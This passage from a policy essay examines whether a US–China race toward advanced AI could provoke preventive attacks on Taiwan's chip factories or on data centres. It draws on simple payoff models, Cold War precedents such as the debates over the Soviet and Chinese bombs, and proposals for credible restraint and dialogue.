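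A state considering a preventive attack would also need to recognise the danger in advance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the military balance.

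### Taiwan and the data centres

Taiwan might be a more tempting target than anything in the United States. TSMC's factories are concentrated on an island near the Chinese coast, while American data centres are spread across the country. Beijing also claims Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry that an AI race would make an existing crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. On this view, AI could lead Beijing to attack if it was already close to doing so, even if AI was not the main reason for fighting.

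China would gain less from destroying TSMC's factories than it might hope, because American data centres would keep the chips they have and the United States could expand production elsewhere. In the example, suppose a war might fail to stop A's rise, and that B still gets nothing next period if it fails. An attack is then worth 60 to B, plus 70 times the probability that it stops A's rise. That probability must be above 57% for an attack to be worth more than the 100 B gets from peace. To justify an attack, Beijing would have to be fairly sure that losing TSMC would cripple American AI for good.

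Attacks on data centres would face the same difficulty, because a rival could rebuild them or move its work elsewhere. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that data centres are now military targets. The bombing is weak evidence about whether anyone would start a war to destroy them, because Iran was already in conflict with the United States.

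Cyberattacks would be less likely to start a war, and the attacker might escape blame. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that such attacks would be enough to stop a determined state's AI programme.

### Why leaders might hold back

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely. AGI means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI, they think the risk depends on the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect whichever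 country gets it first to stay ahead.

Those beliefs could be wrong. Fearon argues that AI would not leave a nuclear power as exposed as B is in the example. He writes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even very advanced AI probably could not make a country confident of destroying a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The operation would be enormously complicated, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could use decoys or disconnect its control systems from outside networks. A colleague suggested to Fearon that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep some in Qinghai Lake, deep inland. Fearon is equally doubtful about a perfect missile defence, because an attacker could smuggle bombs in or send them by undersea drone.

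If Fearon is right, a leading state's promises become easier to believe. In the example, A could not be trusted because a war next period would cost it only 10. Suppose instead that B's surviving nuclear weapons would make such a war cost A more than 20. A would then expect less than 90 − 20 = 70 from fighting, so it would rather leave B with 30 than go to war. If B also received 100 now, its total would be 130, as much as it could expect from attacking.

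This argument applies only to things that A could not take without fighting a nuclear power. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize or hold less vital territory, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a possible case. China's nuclear weapons protect the mainland much better than they protect its claim to the island, so leaders who value unification above almost everything else could still see an American lead as the permanent loss of Taiwan.

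*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) makes a similar argument about conventional war. Enemies adapt, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have left its army cut off in the Ardennes. AI might have identified this as the best gamble available, but the army could still have been cut off. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and even netting. Weisiger thinks better AI would give an army real advantages, but the army would still need a steady supply of machines to replace those it lost. A country that won on the battlefield might also fail to control the territory it conquered, as the United States did in Afghanistan.

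Both arguments are better evidence that leaders should not be frightened than that they won't be. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can actually do. Weisiger also expects preventive war to be unlikely only insofar as policymakers share his scepticism. They may share it for now. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which reduces the risk of an attack but leaves them unprepared for other dangers.

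The idea that sabotage would deter a bid for dominance also has problems. No clear line separates a bid for superintelligence from the training of another commercial model, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the idea's premises, beginning with whether China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. It also points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. They might press ahead without thinking much about China's limits, although the US government would probably take more control once China began sabotaging them.

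*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* acknowledges that the transition to superintelligence could make great-power relations more volatile, but proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could "ride out" the arrival of AGI whoever developed it first. In the example, B's attack would be less likely to work if A were more resilient, and B would have less to fear from waiting if it were more resilient itself.

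### When the leader attacks

Burdette and Demelash find that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from getting one. Suppose A alone has advanced AI and would win a war with 95% probability now, but with only 60% once B has it too. If winning now is worth 200 to A and the war costs it 10, attacking is worth 180 on average. Peace can give A at most 100 now and 50 later, so A attacks. A would hold back only if the war cost it more than 40, which seems likely against a nuclear-armed country.

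Some Americans have already raised the possibility of a preventive attack. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official under Obama, asked the government to consider how to stop China from achieving AGI first. The options included espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, and some would be used before China had achieved AGI. Stokes also wanted agencies to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might one day use them.

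The United States can also slow China by refusing to sell it chips, which is less drastic than attacking. A government that trusts its export controls has less reason to consider bombing. This is a serious argument for controls, but they reduce only the danger that the United States will attack. As Thompson fears, the same controls could give Beijing a stronger reason to strike first.

### The American nuclear monopoly

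The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to defend it by force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make such weapons before that country became a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such ideas were surprisingly common within the American government and armed forces.

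Talk of preventive war continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman told the country in a radio address that Americans did not believe in preventive war.

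The United States had practical as well as moral reasons not to launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. In May 1949 the Harmon report, a military study, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. An attack might therefore have started a terrible war without defeating the Soviet Union. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

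The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. It had no good way to reach American bomb factories, and Stalin's spies and crash programme gave him reason to expect his own bomb within a few years. This fits Katzke and Futerman's point that a country that expects to catch up can wait. China's leaders may think much the same about AI today, but they would have less reason to wait if they thought self-improving AI would widen the gap every month.

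### Plans against China's bomb

Washington again considered a preventive attack when China was close to building a bomb, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would dominate Asia. In July 1963 the American diplomat Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together against China's programme. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials went on to study air strikes, sabotage and raids by Taiwanese forces.

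In 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that bombing would probably only delay the arsenal. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important sites were. That doubt gained some support when China's first bomb used uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected.

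On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than attack without provocation. They were still willing to explore joint action with Moscow, but when national security adviser McGeorge Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China carried out its test on 16 October. The danger that had seemed to justify a war proved bearable, and within eight years President Nixon was in Beijing to improve relations.

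Officials in both cases thought they could tolerate another nuclear power, even if they disliked it. Someone who believes that the first country with superintelligence would control the others forever could fairly object that neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb posed such a threat. Some officials in 1950, however, did believe that the Soviet bomb threatened American survival.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

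In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a wider pattern in cases between 1941 and 2000 in which governments attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks are rare, so including those that were only considered gave them more cases to compare. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if the two had very different foreign policy interests, or if the other country was highly autocratic.

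All three factors apply to China from Washington's perspective, since the two countries fought in Korea, their interests conflict over Taiwan, and China is an autocracy. Only the first two apply to the United States from Beijing's perspective. This gives a little support to Burdette and Demelash's view that the leading country is more likely to attack, at least while the United States is ahead.

But the countries whose nuclear programmes have been attacked were much weaker than China. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of these countries had nuclear weapons. No great power has attacked another's nuclear programme in peacetime, although the Soviet Union considered striking China's in 1969.

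These attacks also had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. An attack works best when the target has one vital building and depends on foreigners to replace it. TSMC's factories partly fit that description, since nobody could replace them soon, but American AI as a whole does not, because it has many data centres and thousands of skilled engineers.

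### Would the leader keep sharing?

In the example, sharing prevents the war by keeping B's later chance of victory at 60%, so it works only if B expects A to keep sharing next period. Suppose B's chance of victory falls back to 10% if A stops. Peace then gives B up to 100 now, plus 50 times the probability that A continues. B will choose not to attack only if it thinks that probability is at least 60%. American chip policy has changed many times since 2018, so Beijing could reasonably put the probability lower.

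A would have a strong motive to stop sharing its technology, because by the next period doing so could cut B's chance of victory to 10% and let A keep the 50 it would otherwise have to give up. B therefore has no more reason to believe a promise to share technology than a promise to divide the prize.

A might not make the promise in the first place, because it may not expect an attack. If B does not see the power shift coming, it would accept 60 now, which is what a war over this period alone would be worth to it, and nothing later. That would leave A with 140. If B sees the shift coming and attacks, A gets only 50. Sharing and giving B enough to keep the peace guarantees A 70, so A does better to share only if it thinks B is more than 78% likely to attack. Experts who have studied the question put the probability of war far below that. If Washington believes them, the case for sharing as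 a way to avoid an attack is weaker.

Giving B something permanent would partly solve the problem. A cannot recall published weights or know-how, but they lose their value as AI improves, and chips age even faster. B would therefore need either continuing supplies or the ability to make the technology itself, and A has strong reasons to withhold that ability.

B could instead threaten to attack as soon as A stopped sharing, before B's chance of victory had fallen very far. This could discourage A from stopping, but would also make any interruption dangerous. Washington might halt deliveries because of a smuggling case or a tariff dispute, and Beijing might take the halt as the start of a bid for dominance. Japan in 1941 is a worrying precedent, since its leaders treated the loss of American oil as a deadline for going to war.

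### Making restraint believable

A leader that cannot promise to share might instead promise not to use its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had the power to do so. They are not certain that such power is possible, but they worry that a rival might attack because it believes the United States is about to gain it.

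They give two reasons why ordinary reassurance would be difficult. AI could make the United States so powerful that penalties that matter today would no longer restrain it. Its intentions could also change, either because a new president took office or because the prospect of dominance changed those already in government.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not help much either. A costly gesture is informative only if an aggressive government would be unwilling to make it. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive United States would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack, because it would go on to dominate everyone else, so it would gladly spend the same amount and wait. In their formal model, a promise backed by a penalty is credible only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise.

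One way to create such a penalty is to leave something valuable with a third party. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would reverse the present situation, in which Washington can cut Chinese companies off from chips they rent abroad.

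Patell and Guest see several problems with this. A very powerful United States might take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. In the example, A would gain 40 by taking back the share it had promised B, so its deposit would have to be worth more than 40. If AI then made the prize ten times as valuable, that share would be worth 400, and the original deposit could be too small. They also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

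They also propose that Congress take back more control over decisions to use force, and that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A more speculative proposal is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, but a rival would have to trust that the United States had no other weapons hidden away.

The paper is more hopeful about avoiding an attack when it no longer assumes that China is certain of the worst. Beijing may doubt that AI can give one country such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If it thought each of these was 70% likely given the ones before, it would put the chance of all three at only 34%. In the example, suppose B keeps its present 70% chance of victory unless the feared shift happens. It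 then attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 50% likely. The United States could therefore prevent an attack with modest measures, even if China remained seriously worried, as long as they kept that fear below the point at which war looked better than waiting.

Patell and Guest leave open whether a deliberate balance of AI capabilities would work better than restraint. The advantage of a balance is that China could judge its own strength without guessing what a future American president will want. But the United States would then have to trust a stronger China not to pull ahead.

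Rendall and colleagues suggest the easier step of sharing methods for keeping AI under human control, much as the United States publicised the locks on its nuclear weapons. They hope this would show that neither side wants a race. But like the locks, sharing these methods would do little to calm a government that feared the gap in power itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A government deciding whether to attack also has to judge how close its rival is. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other's AI can do. A faster and more open race might be safer because governments would have less to guess about. Miles Brundage in effect warns that speed is itself a danger, since competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Official talks could provide some of that openness without speeding up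 the race.

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement may reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not address the fear of falling behind in AI.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Before that month's talks between Trump and Xi, Stokes had said the best realistic result was for both sides to call them constructive. But in October China proposed its export controls on AI technologies, and in November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Whatever officials have told each other in private, these measures gave each government more reason to expect the other to cut it off.

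A dialogue would do more to prevent an attack if it covered what might trigger one. The two governments could warn each other of changes to chip controls, or explain what they would regard as a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman think a larger agreement is possible because each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected the other to. For such an agreement to last, each side would need to be able to detect whether the other was secretly building superintelligence, and to do so early enough to respond without going to war.
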